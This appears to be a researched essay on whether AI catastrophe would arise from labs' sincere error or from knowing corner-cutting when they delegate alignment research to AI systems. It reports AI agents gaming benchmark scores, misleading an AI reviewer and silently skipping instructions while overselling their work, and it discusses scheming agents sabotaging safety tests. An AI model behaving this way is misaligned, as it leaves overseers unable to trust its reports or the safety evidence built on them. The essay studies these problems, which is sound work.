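# Will AI catastrophe come from labs knowingly cutting corners or sincerely trusting flawed alignment evidence?

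## The plan to have AI systems align their successors

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence system pursue what its developers intend. A system that pursues something else is misaligned. Misalignment can be minor, as when a chatbot flatters a user who needed candour. But the leading AI companies, usually called labs, are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that the power of such a system could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction".

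People who fear that outcome disagree about how a lab would let it happen. Some expect sincere error, in which a lab goes ahead because it wrongly believes its system is safe. Others expect knowing corner-cutting, in which a lab goes ahead even though it believes the risk is serious or its checks are inadequate. Both groups are considering labs' plan to use AI systems for much of the research meant to make later systems safe, a practice called automated alignment research.

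An AI system can produce flawed research deliberately or by mistake. Scheming is the covert, strategic pursuit of a goal that the developers do not want. A scheming research agent might plant a flaw in a safety test so that its successor passes. Slop is output that looks good at first glance but is wrong or empty, without any intent to deceive, such as a fluent proof with an invalid step. A lab that searches a system for hidden motives and finds none therefore still knows little about whether the system's research is correct.

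In most fields, people discover bad research by building on it and seeing what fails. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced physicists to drop it. The mistake was tolerable because believing in the aether hurt nobody.

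Nobody can safely run the equivalent experiment on a superintelligence. It would mean giving the system the power to do serious harm and watching whether it did, and if it did, there might be no one left who could revise the method. Researchers therefore study stand-ins, such as tests of honesty, small models deliberately made misaligned, and probes that read a model's internal activity. They then have to judge how far the results apply to a system more capable than any they have tested. Bowkis and colleagues consider this a prime case of a hard-to-check task, one that has no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

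### Handing over, one generation at a time

OpenAI gave the plan its best-known form in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, with a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and use it to align superintelligence. OpenAI added that a solution had to include evidence that would convince the machine learning and safety community. That condition guards against overconfidence within the lab, but wrong evidence could still convince the community.

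In the procedure Bowkis and colleagues describe, many copies of the current system, Agent N, work alongside human researchers on methods for aligning its successor, Agent N+1. This work produces a safety assessment, which uses many pieces of evidence to reach an overall judgement of how likely Agent N+1 is to be dangerous. They express this as an estimate of P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence). If the estimate is good enough, the lab puts Agent N+1 to work, and it helps produce the assessment of Agent N+2. The hope is that each system will be only a little more capable than the one before, so that the older system can still align it.

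The plan depends on Agent 0 not scheming, because its work supplies the evidence about Agent 1, whose work supplies the evidence about Agent 2. If Agent N+1 will do alignment research, the lab must assess both its motives and whether anyone will be able to check that research well enough to judge Agent N+2. Small doubts about each handover compound. If each of ten handovers independently had a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten were sound would be about 60%.

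AI agents take on more of the alignment work as they improve. Early on, they tune models against alignment tests, build new test environments and monitor other models' output, while humans choose the targets and put the safety assessment together. Later, the agents propose whole research directions and write more and more of the assessment, using concepts that may be unfamiliar to people. By then, human researchers mainly read the results, as a funding body does with a grant.

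The plan could fail because a scheming agent sabotages the research, or because humans and agents find no method that works and know it. It could also fail because the research looks compelling but contains errors that nobody catches, so the lab is confident it has succeeded when it has not. Bowkis and colleagues write about these undetected errors, which are also the concern of people who expect sincere error. Knowing corner-cutting could happen in a case that Bowkis and colleagues set aside, where the lab knows it has no solution and has to decide whether to stop.

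### How far the labs have gone

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic described delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but said of systems that could design their own successors unaided, "We are not there yet". In September, it estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, on a scale developed by the nonprofit Epoch AI. AI collaborated with humans on more than 90% of the work and ran none of it fully autonomously, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), a Reuters story published by KSL. About 30,000 agents were at work on the main internal platform at any one time. Anthropic screened each of their actions beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 across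 a billion decisions that month.

The 26% covers all AI research, most of which aims at capability. In a sample week in July, safety received about 6% of Anthropic's research computing and 12% of the computing used for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic called those figures conservative because it classed work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally. In alignment research, delegation has begun with faults that a benchmark can score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), for example, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 reduced deception and sycophancy. The handover is still at an early stage, and people make the judgements that matter most.

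This early stage is moving fast. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, with AI responsible for much of the gain. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

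Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence, worked out what a doubling implies in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If the extra speed comes from algorithms, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so effective labour must have grown four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which brings her estimate to roughly tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. In principle, alignment researchers can get the same speed-up, but people still have to read and judge the results,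 and they can't do that ten times faster.

### How a lab decides that a model is safe enough

Before releasing a model, a lab tests it for dangerous abilities, honesty and misbehaviour under pressure. The lab publishes the main results in a system card, a document that also describes the model's abilities and known faults. Anthropic also writes risk reports, which use such evidence to argue for a conclusion about the risk of catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from misaligned autonomous action to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

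Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rests its case on misalignment on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned across all its behaviour without the lab knowing. As evidence for this, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, exercises with training processes it designed to be adversarial, the training these particular models received, and direct tests of their alignment. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong: a model might have more hidden ability than the lab thinks, its tendencies might change suddenly with scale, or it might recognise tests more often than anyone has noticed. One section contains Claude's own review of the assessment, so a model already has a small part in judging the evidence as well as producing it.

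The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026) noted that the overall rating for misalignment went from "very low" to "low". It also noted that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, meaning models now score too near the top for the tests to tell them apart.

Outside reviewers see some of this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much wider access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

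Executives then decide whether a rating of "low" is low enough, weighing it against the downsides of delay. Labs write thresholds in advance partly to narrow this discretion, but people still have to interpret them. Anthropic's policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, where automation is a plausible cause. In its filing to go public, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra concluded from the public evidence that it already had.

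### Is alignment nearly solved?

Sincere error requires people who honestly believe current alignment methods are good enough, and some do. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reported that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. It also reported that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research. Neither was speaking for a company that sells AI models. Garriga-Alonso had previously worked at FAR.AI and Redwood Research, both safety organisations.

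They are optimistic partly because modern language models learn first from vast amounts of human text, and so pick up a working grasp of human values that researchers in 2019 were unsure how to teach. Progress has also come in many small steps, which lets labs fix faults in one model before building the next. Garriga-Alonso thinks that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK", because new models cost too much and improve too smoothly for any one of them to suddenly gain a decisive advantage.

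Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, agrees that safeguards can develop step by step with the models. But he told Transformer that the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode", since today's models are not really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, thinks the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than humans, and that current methods have not yet been tested on it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, expects much to break down once models are qualitatively far beyond human level. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also expects trouble when AI systems surpass humans and gain many more ways to hide what they do. He has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

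The main question is whether failures will keep appearing while they are still small. If they do, developers will get the many tries that Garriga-Alonso describes. But if a system can gain the ability to hide its faults, or to act on them irreversibly, between one generation and the next, a good record with weaker models is little evidence that the first model with that ability will be safe. Anthropic's doubled pace leaves less time to learn from each step, though it does not refute the optimists, because the steps could stay small and just come more often. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the company looks great if the problems are within range of its approaches, but that things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that.

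Two of the objections are more about effort than difficulty, since a solvable problem could still go unsolved if nobody is required to solve it. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks safe AI is possible but companies will not make it without regulation. Greenblatt has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% if there were the political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

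### Two accounts and three questions

John Wentworth's *The case against AI control research* (2025) is the best-known statement of the view that catastrophe would come from labs sincerely trusting flawed alignment evidence. It describes a lab that asks a roughly human-level AI how to align superintelligence, gets a plausible but wrong answer that its researchers can't tell from a real solution, and builds the superintelligence in good faith. This could happen without anyone lying or any AI scheming.

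On the corner-cutting account, the lab understands the danger roughly correctly. Its tests have found problems, or its staff know that the tests are too limited. The lab proceeds anyway because its leaders believe that a rival is close behind and would be no more careful, so stopping would give up the lead without reducing the danger.

To tell the accounts apart in a particular case, we need to know what the lab believed, what its evidence warranted, and whether it would have acted differently without rivals. Internal estimates and messages are better guides to what a lab believed than its public statements. But people within a lab may believe different things. The alignment team may have doubts that are left out of a brief, reassuring summary to executives. The lab would then be going ahead against the judgement of the staff who knew most, without its executives realising it.

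A competent outsider with the same files should judge what the evidence justified. A lab that honestly trusts a weak argument has still made an error, but the lab can less easily claim to have been mistaken if its own documents describe the argument as weak.

The question about rivals is whether a lab would have acted differently without them, and the answer doesn't determine the answers to the other two questions. A lab might knowingly cut corners with no competitor in sight, going ahead despite a serious risk out of ambition or because it expects great benefits from the technology. Or a lab in a hurry might stop testing at the first result that seems to show the system is safe, and sincerely believe it, even though it would have kept testing with another year and no rival.

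## Wentworth's argument that labs will sincerely accept a false solution

In *The case against AI control research*, independent alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that his colleagues are working on the wrong danger. AI control research tries to limit the harm that AI systems could do if they were scheming. Wentworth thinks scheming by the first very useful AI systems is only a small part of the risk to humanity, and that most of the rest comes from labs fooling themselves into accepting a false solution to alignment.

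Wentworth simplifies the future into two stages. The first is early transformative AI, his term for roughly human-level AI that can greatly speed up research but is much weaker than superintelligence. The second is superintelligence, which he expects to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone first solves some hard technical problems. He thinks the main danger comes from the second stage. Early transformative AI matters because a lab will ask it to solve those problems, and the outcome of the second stage then depends on whether its answer is right.

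Wentworth expects the answer to be slop, which the lab's alignment team can't safely test on a real superintelligence. The team also has little relevant experience, because it has spent its time aligning near-term systems. In his scenario, the team concludes that it has solved the problem. The lab then implements the false solution, lets the AI improve itself faster, and discovers the mistake too late or never.

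Wentworth illustrates this with an online search for "baby peacock", which gave him AI-generated pictures of tiny birds with full, fanned-out tails. Real peacock chicks look nothing like that. Someone who has never seen one can't tell from the pictures that they're wrong, so at some point somebody has to look at an actual bird.

Wentworth thinks that adding more stages between early transformative AI and superintelligence doesn't fix the plan, because every handover faces the same problem. He also doubts that lessons from one system will hold for the next. Today's reasoning models write text before they answer, and people can read it. If developers reached much stronger AI by making that text so long that it resembled the records of a whole society, nobody could read more than a small fraction of it. Spot checks would help little because each passage would depend on so much else. Some passages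 would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole were well aligned. Reassuring passages would also prove little, just as a charity can talk constantly about reducing poverty while its work has different effects.

### Seven variants, two of them not sincere

Wentworth lists seven variants of the story, which he thinks account for much of the probability. In four of them, the researchers misjudge the AI's work:

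- The AI is sycophantic and produces clever arguments that the team's favourite ideas will succeed.
- A researcher asks the AI to attack its own proposal or prove that it will work. The resulting arguments have subtle, fatal gaps, because it is easier to find an argument that convinces these particular people than to find a solution.
- Someone probes the AI, correctly concludes that it isn't scheming, and wrongly infers that its research is sound.
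- Someone designs a test to tell real solutions from slop, but the test measures something else. Wentworth thinks this is what usually happens when people run experiments in a field they don't yet understand.

In a fifth variant, the alignment team works in good faith, but their large organisation is hard to direct and builds a simplified version of their solution that doesn't work. The error is still sincere, although the researchers may have been right.

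In one of the other two variants, the lab never asks its alignment team to work on superintelligence, or has no such team. It therefore has no false solution to believe in, though its leaders may be honestly complacent. In the other, the leaders ask but mostly want the appearance of safety, and they may know that the problem is unsolved.

Wentworth can list all seven variants together because he is contrasting scheming with everything else. He doesn't compare sincere error with knowing corner-cutting or say how the probability divides among the variants. A reader could accept his case against control research and still expect most catastrophes to come from leaders who didn't want to know.

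One commenter objected that if corporate leaders are greedy or reckless, no technical research will fix that, so these variants can't count against control research in particular. Wentworth answered that technical understanding changes what leaders do. In a well-understood field such as electrical engineering, companies can apply the knowledge cheaply, regulators can build rules on it, and even mediocre researchers can avoid confusing themselves. The commenter replied that not asking the alignment team is still a failure of leadership, and that nobody expects to understand early transformative AI that well.

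Wentworth is probably right that fewer leaders would be tempted to skip caution if it required less sacrifice. But his remedy requires the deep understanding that the lab in his story lacks. Until somebody has that understanding, caution will still require large sacrifices, and it will matter a great deal whether leaders are willing to make them.

### How much of the risk is slop?

Wentworth calls his story the "median" path to catastrophe and describes it as an extrapolation of how major labs already behave. He gives no probability for it, and the only figures in the post are in a footnote, where he says that 2% to 20% is a sensible range for the chance that early transformative AI schemes successfully. If successful scheming is a small part of the total risk, say at most a quarter, then a 20% chance of it implies a total risk of at least 80%, while a 2% chance implies a total of only 8%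 or more. Someone could therefore agree with him that scheming is a small part of the risk without being as pessimistic as he is.

Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research and is a leading advocate of control research, called the post a reasonable account of the limits of his approach, but he was not convinced that control should get less than about 20% of safety research. He thought it was clearly worthwhile to stop early systems from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale, and that the burden of proof lay with anyone who wanted to ignore the danger. He also argued that slop would be much harder to fix if the AIs producing it were scheming.

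Wentworth replied that early systems probably won't scheme enough, or competently enough, for scheming to be the main issue. Scheming might not arise by default, the AIs might fail to cooperate with one another, or people might catch them just by reading their reasoning. He said that if slop and scheming both stayed at about their current levels, slop would be by far the bigger obstacle to using AI for alignment. About eight months later, he wrote that the two of them had found their central disagreement, over how likely and how fixable early scheming is, but had never debated it. His ranking of the two dangers therefore depends on a judgement that neither man has defended at length.

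Another commenter put invented numbers into Wentworth's two-stage model. Humanity has to survive both stages, so an early risk of 10% and a later risk of 99% give a survival chance of 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. The commenter assumed that a billion dollars spent on either stage would roughly double the odds of surviving it. Spending it on control would cut the early risk to 5% and raise the overall chance of survival to 0.95%. Spending it on alignment would cut the later risk to 98% and raise the overall chance to 1.8%.

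The first row below gives those figures, and the others apply the same assumption to lower later risks.

| Early risk, later risk | Survival with no spending | Survival if money goes to the early stage | Survival if money goes to the later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| 10%, 50% | 45% | 47.5% | 60% |
| 10%, 10% | 81% | 85.5% | 85.5% |

The table supports Wentworth's order of priorities as long as the later risk is larger. The money does 18 times as much good at the later stage in the first row, and six times as much in the second. The arithmetic doesn't show that control research is a waste, and the commenter concluded that both kinds of work deserved billions.

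The model also treats the two stages as independent, which Shlegeris disputes. If scheming makes slop harder to fix, reducing scheming early also lowers the later risk, and the table understates the value of control. The 99% covers every way the later stage could go wrong, including a lab knowingly racing ahead, so the calculation doesn't estimate how common sincere error would be.

### Why an AI could be brilliant at physics and sloppy at alignment

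One reader doubted that a lab would still be getting slop from an AI that was solving long-standing puzzles in physics or biology and making surprising predictions that turned out to be true. Wentworth answered that the same AI could make real breakthroughs in fields where people can check the results and still produce slop in alignment, where they can't.

His explanation is based on how labs train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the score comes from running a program or checking a proof, it is fairly hard to score well with a wrong answer. When answers are hard to check, the score may have to come from people, who make predictable errors. Suppose reviewers slightly favour papers that build on their own ideas. They might give six out of ten to a sound paper that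 calls their approach a dead end, and eight to a flawed paper that extends it. Over thousands of such scores, the model learns to extend the reviewers' approach. If most experts in a field share a mistaken belief and reward answers that agree with it, the model learns to repeat the mistake, even if it could have worked out the truth.

Another commenter doubted that the AI itself could fail to notice this, since an AI at least as good at alignment research as he was would surely know when it was writing slop. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that a language model that could write excellent research in response to one prompt might, in response to another, imitate the many less competent people in its training data. It would then be predicting what those people would write and have no particular reason to consider what a better researcher would write. Being able to recognise an error doesn't give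 a system any drive to avoid it, and Wentworth saw nothing in the usual training objectives that would supply one.

Wentworth thought the pattern was already visible in early 2025, when AI did its most impressive work in mathematics and programming competitions and got sloppier as its work got harder to check. But he also thought strong AI was probably still one breakthrough away, on the scale of the transformer, the 2017 neural network design behind today's language models. He acknowledged that extrapolating from current systems to a different kind of AI makes much less sense. That weakens the evidence from today's sloppy work, but it affects the argument about training less, because that argument would apply to any system that learns from the approval of people who can't tell good work from bad.

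### Starting with research that people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a way around the problem in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He points out that much alignment research resembles ordinary science. Researchers can test whether a method reduces deception in a small model, or whether a tool for reading a model's internal activity predicts its behaviour, and mathematicians can check a formal proof. He worries about the rest, which he calls conceptual research, where the only way to evaluate a claim is to think and argue about it. People have a poor record of settling such arguments, as philosophy and futurism show.

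Carlsmith would automate the testable research first. Large numbers of AIs could run experiments on how to supervise AI, how to see what happens inside it, and how its behaviour carries over from tasks that people can check to tasks that they can't. Labs could then use the improved methods to judge conceptual work. The first goal would be an AI that safely does alignment research at the level of the best human experts, which he thinks is much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly. He also expects companies to have commercial reasons to fix sycophancy and cheating, because these problems spoil AI's work on product design and cancer research too.

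A commenter on the essay replied that ordinary science depends on conceptual insight more than Carlsmith allows. The commenter had found two estimates of how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they release, one of about one millisecond and one of about ten. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both numbers. The researchers behind the shorter estimate had probably measured how fast the chemicals cleared from the gap between cells and assumed this was the same as reabsorption. Someone had to notice that assumption before anyone could test it.

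Carlsmith agreed that science needs such thinking, but said that experiments could still test the explanation once an AI had suggested it. The commenter then raised a harder problem, which is that a person can usually confirm a gap that an AI points out in a paper, but has no comparable way to confirm the AI's report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that developers face the same difficulty in other sciences and have every incentive to overcome it.

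This is only partly reassuring, because a safety assessment has to include a judgement that nothing important is missing. Another commenter noted that companies can measure progress in capability by revenue or chip production, and can recover from failures and try again, whereas alignment depends on fallible human judgement. Carlsmith largely agreed, and said capability research was very possibly inherently easier to automate. His plan would shrink the part of the problem that people can't check, and a lab that followed it would be much harder to fool than the one in Wentworth's story. The lab would also need time to run those experiments, and Carlsmith stresses that slowing capability research remains extremely important even if his plan works.

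Joshua Clymer, another AI safety researcher, answered a related worry in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). The worry, which he summarises as "garbage-in, garbage-out", is that if people don't know how to align a superintelligence, an AI that learns from their judgements will repeat their bad ideas. Clymer proposes rewarding AIs for good reasoning instead of for conclusions the graders agree with. Graders would score how well an AI updates its beliefs on new evidence and whether it spots important uncertainties, using questions on which they had no strong opinions, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment. Developers would train several such AIs under slightly different conditions and consult them as a panel. To test the training, they could withhold all alignment research from 2020 to 2025 and see how much of it the AIs rediscovered.

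On this approach, the graders need only recognise when an AI is improving its beliefs, even if they don't know the right answers at the start. The AI needs only to reach better conclusions than people would have reached without it. One reader objected that slop is a problem because it is so hard to tell from good work, and that Clymer was treating it as merely bad work. The reader had found that catching a model's subtle mistakes in mathematics took longer than doing the work from scratch. Clymer replied that the training would teach models to find such mistakes, insofar as people can identify them.

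The main weakness, which Clymer acknowledges, is that the method fails if the AI is badly misaligned to begin with, for example if its goal is to maximise human approval. Such an AI would seem to seek the truth only as long as that earned approval. Wentworth expects training to produce something close to this tendency, and Clymer himself finds it plausible that AI will be extremely sycophantic by default. His proposal could improve on human judgement once a lab has ruled out such misalignment, but it leaves open how the lab would do so.

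### Is slop just weak AI?

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, found Wentworth's argument plausible and concluded that, if slop is the danger, safety researchers should help make AI less prone to it, even though this would probably speed up AI progress overall. He wanted models that can identify the limits of their knowledge, apply that knowledge consistently, and correct their mistakes instead of defending them.

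Steven Byrnes, who also works on alignment, replied that an AI that produces slop is an AI that doesn't work very well, so making it less sloppy means making it more capable, which brings superintelligence closer. He also questioned why, in Wentworth's story, the AI's ideas for improving itself would be any better than its safety ideas, which sound good but don't work.

Demski answered that developers can quickly test whether a change makes a model perform better. Even a sloppy AI can speed up progress, because they can discard its hundreds of useless suggestions and keep the few that help. Long-term effects are much harder to test, so mistakes about them would pile up. He had watched a developer who at first thought a new AI coding tool was magic lose enthusiasm over a few hours and conclude that its makers had tuned it for the simple examples people try first. Demski expects later systems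 to keep up the good impression for months or years. This is a good reply to Byrnes's puzzle because it explains how a lab could have rapidly improving AI and bad alignment research at the same time, but it doesn't answer his worry about speeding up the race.

Byrnes objected on more basic grounds that it hardly mattered whether an early AI failed to solve alignment by producing convincing nonsense, sabotaging the work, or admitting "I don't know", because people would build superintelligence anyway. He added that some people persuade themselves they have solved alignment without any help from AI. Demski conceded that his proposal depended on the difference between these failures. An honest "I don't know" is much better than convincing slop only if it might make a lab stop. He agreed that if the leading labs would go ahead even when their own AI doubted that it was safe, giving them better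 AI would be a bad idea.

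## Whether a lab could tell that its alignment work had failed

A lab that would stop if its alignment work had failed must first detect the failure. Bowkis and colleagues argue that it might not detect it, even if none of the AI agents doing the research were scheming.

Some errors would occur within individual studies. For example, agents might run a flawless experiment that makes a small, deliberately deceptive model honest, and people might wrongly conclude that the method would also work on a far more capable system. Other errors would come from combining sound studies badly. If a lab treats ten studies as independent when they could all be wrong for the same reason, it will be too confident, even if each study reported its own uncertainty correctly.

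Human researchers make both kinds of mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to spot. One reason, as Wentworth points out, is that training rewards whatever reviewers approve, so the errors that survive are the ones reviewers tend to miss. AI errors may also be unfamiliar. For example, an agent might reveal a test to the model being tested by naming a file `scheming_test.py`, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Models can also identify a text's author from very subtle clues, so they might detect a test in ways that no reviewer would think to check.

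Other difficulties grow as agents do more of the research. They can produce so much that reviewers have to hurry, and some arguments about superintelligence may use concepts that people can't understand. Once agents invent their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one will affect every later study that relies on it.

### Ten favourable studies

AI-written studies are especially likely to share flaws, because the agents that write them may have the same weights, training data and training process. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming but all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. The following invented numbers illustrate how much a shared assumption could matter.

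A hypothetical lab starts with a 20% probability that its new model is scheming and runs ten studies. Each study is certain to come out favourable if the model isn't scheming, and has a 50% chance of doing so if it is. Out of 5,120 such models, 1,024 would be scheming, and the other 4,096 would pass every study. If the studies are independent, half the scheming models would pass the first study, half of those would pass the second, and so on, leaving one after the tenth. Ten favourable results therefore leave a 1 in 4,097 chance that the model is scheming, or about 0.02%.

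Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that an assumption behind all ten studies is false, and that every study would then look favourable even for a schemer. On average, about 102 of the 1,024 schemers would pass for this reason, and about one more would pass by luck. The probability that a model that passes is a schemer would then be 103 in 4,199, or about 2.5%, a hundred times higher than without the shared false assumption.

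| Favourable studies | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming if there is a 10% chance of a shared false assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

Ten more studies of the same kind would barely help. Testing the assumption itself would be more useful, since cutting the chance that it is false from 10% to 5% would bring the ten-study figure down to about 1.3%. After a handful of favourable studies, the answer depends almost entirely on how common such flaws are in real alignment research, which nobody knows.

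The lab also has to notice the assumption. It can easily see that two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internal activity, but other connections are harder to find and can change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible would fail at once. A lab could simplify the problem by asking an agent to pick the few most important studies, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from safety engineering, where researchers have proposed using networks of probabilities to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another.

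### Automated research with a score to aim for

AI agents already do well at alignment research when they have a score that measures their success. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an April experiment on a small-scale version of people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A weak model stands in for the people and teaches a stronger one. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

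Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method transferred well to mathematics, where it scored 0.94, but less well to coding, where it scored 0.47, double the human baseline. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse.

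Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, and found no statistically significant gain. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method. But *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives its score as 0.78 and describes no production test of the method that scored 0.97. The researchers suspected that they had set up the trial badly, so the result is weak evidence either way.

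Some agents gamed the scoring. On math problems, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it without consulting the teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but they had predicted none of the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Some shortcuts worked on test questions chosen to differ from the training questions, so passing that test didn't show that a method was sound.

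The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had stronger safeguards. Its agents worked on ten measurable failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the intended task). The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one benchmark for each failure hidden. The agents' top method improved the original model's results on all ten hidden benchmarks. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

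The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the people's methods on all seven, after about six hours of work on average. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so its success was probably partly luck.

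Monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and in eight, it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved its plans. None of the study's reported results came from this cheating. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is less reassuring about agents that would.

The study also included a small-scale test of one AI generation aligning the next. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's score on an alignment audit to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. The audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

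Both experiments support Carlsmith's proposal to begin by automating the research that people can test. They did not test the harder judgements, because people had already chosen what to measure and the agents could see from the score when they were wrong. People can't build a benchmark for a failure they haven't thought of, and no benchmark can settle whether today's results will apply to a superintelligence.

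Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways of training AIs to make such judgements. Developers could train them on similar tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over, but someone would need to judge the hard task to confirm that it had. Developers could also break a hard judgement into pieces that people can check, but some pieces would still require judgement, and nobody yet has a good way to recombine pieces that may share a flaw.

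Wen and colleagues are more hopeful. They think a general solution to learning from a weak supervisor would also help AIs with tasks that are hard to check. They could still understand their agents' ideas, and checking those ideas took much less time than inventing them would have. But they expect that if developers reward only results, agents will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

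### AIs that oversell their work

Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes how AIs behave on tasks without a clear score. When he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. If he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. He almost never saw an AI volunteer that it might have done a bad job.

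Using a second AI as a reviewer helped, but the first AI's write-up often misled the reviewer, sometimes even when Greenblatt had told it to look for exactly the kind of cheating that had occurred. Runs that cheated could get better reviews than runs that had achieved more. In one case he asked an AI to merge several solutions and explain how they differed, and it didn't mention that one of them blatantly cheated until he asked, when it said so immediately. With instructions and checks tailored to particular faults, he resolved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another, but he had to use his own judgement to work out what was going wrong.

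Greenblatt doesn't think these AIs are scheming. He suspects that training on work that is hard to grade has rewarded them for appearing to succeed. His concern is close to Wentworth's, though he is more optimistic that some lab employees will notice the problem and be able to reduce it. He also acknowledges that he gives AIs unusually difficult tasks and lets them work unsupervised for long periods, which probably makes the faults more common.

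He gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he saw would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. But he thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work. If he is right, AIs will probably become much more trustworthy in work that people can easily check while remaining unreliable in some of the alignment research that matters most. A lab could easily take that improvement as evidence that its AIs were reliable in alignment research too.

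In the discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a lab employee who sometimes calls current AIs "pretty aligned" said the post had shown that they were more misaligned than the employee had thought. The employee was still encouraged that today's AIs don't strategically seek power or subvert oversight, which many people had feared they might do at this level of capability. Bad habits are easier to detect than a deliberate plan. But the employee didn't think current AIs were aligned enough to automate alignment research, and worried that developers would fail to make them good at work that is hard to evaluate.

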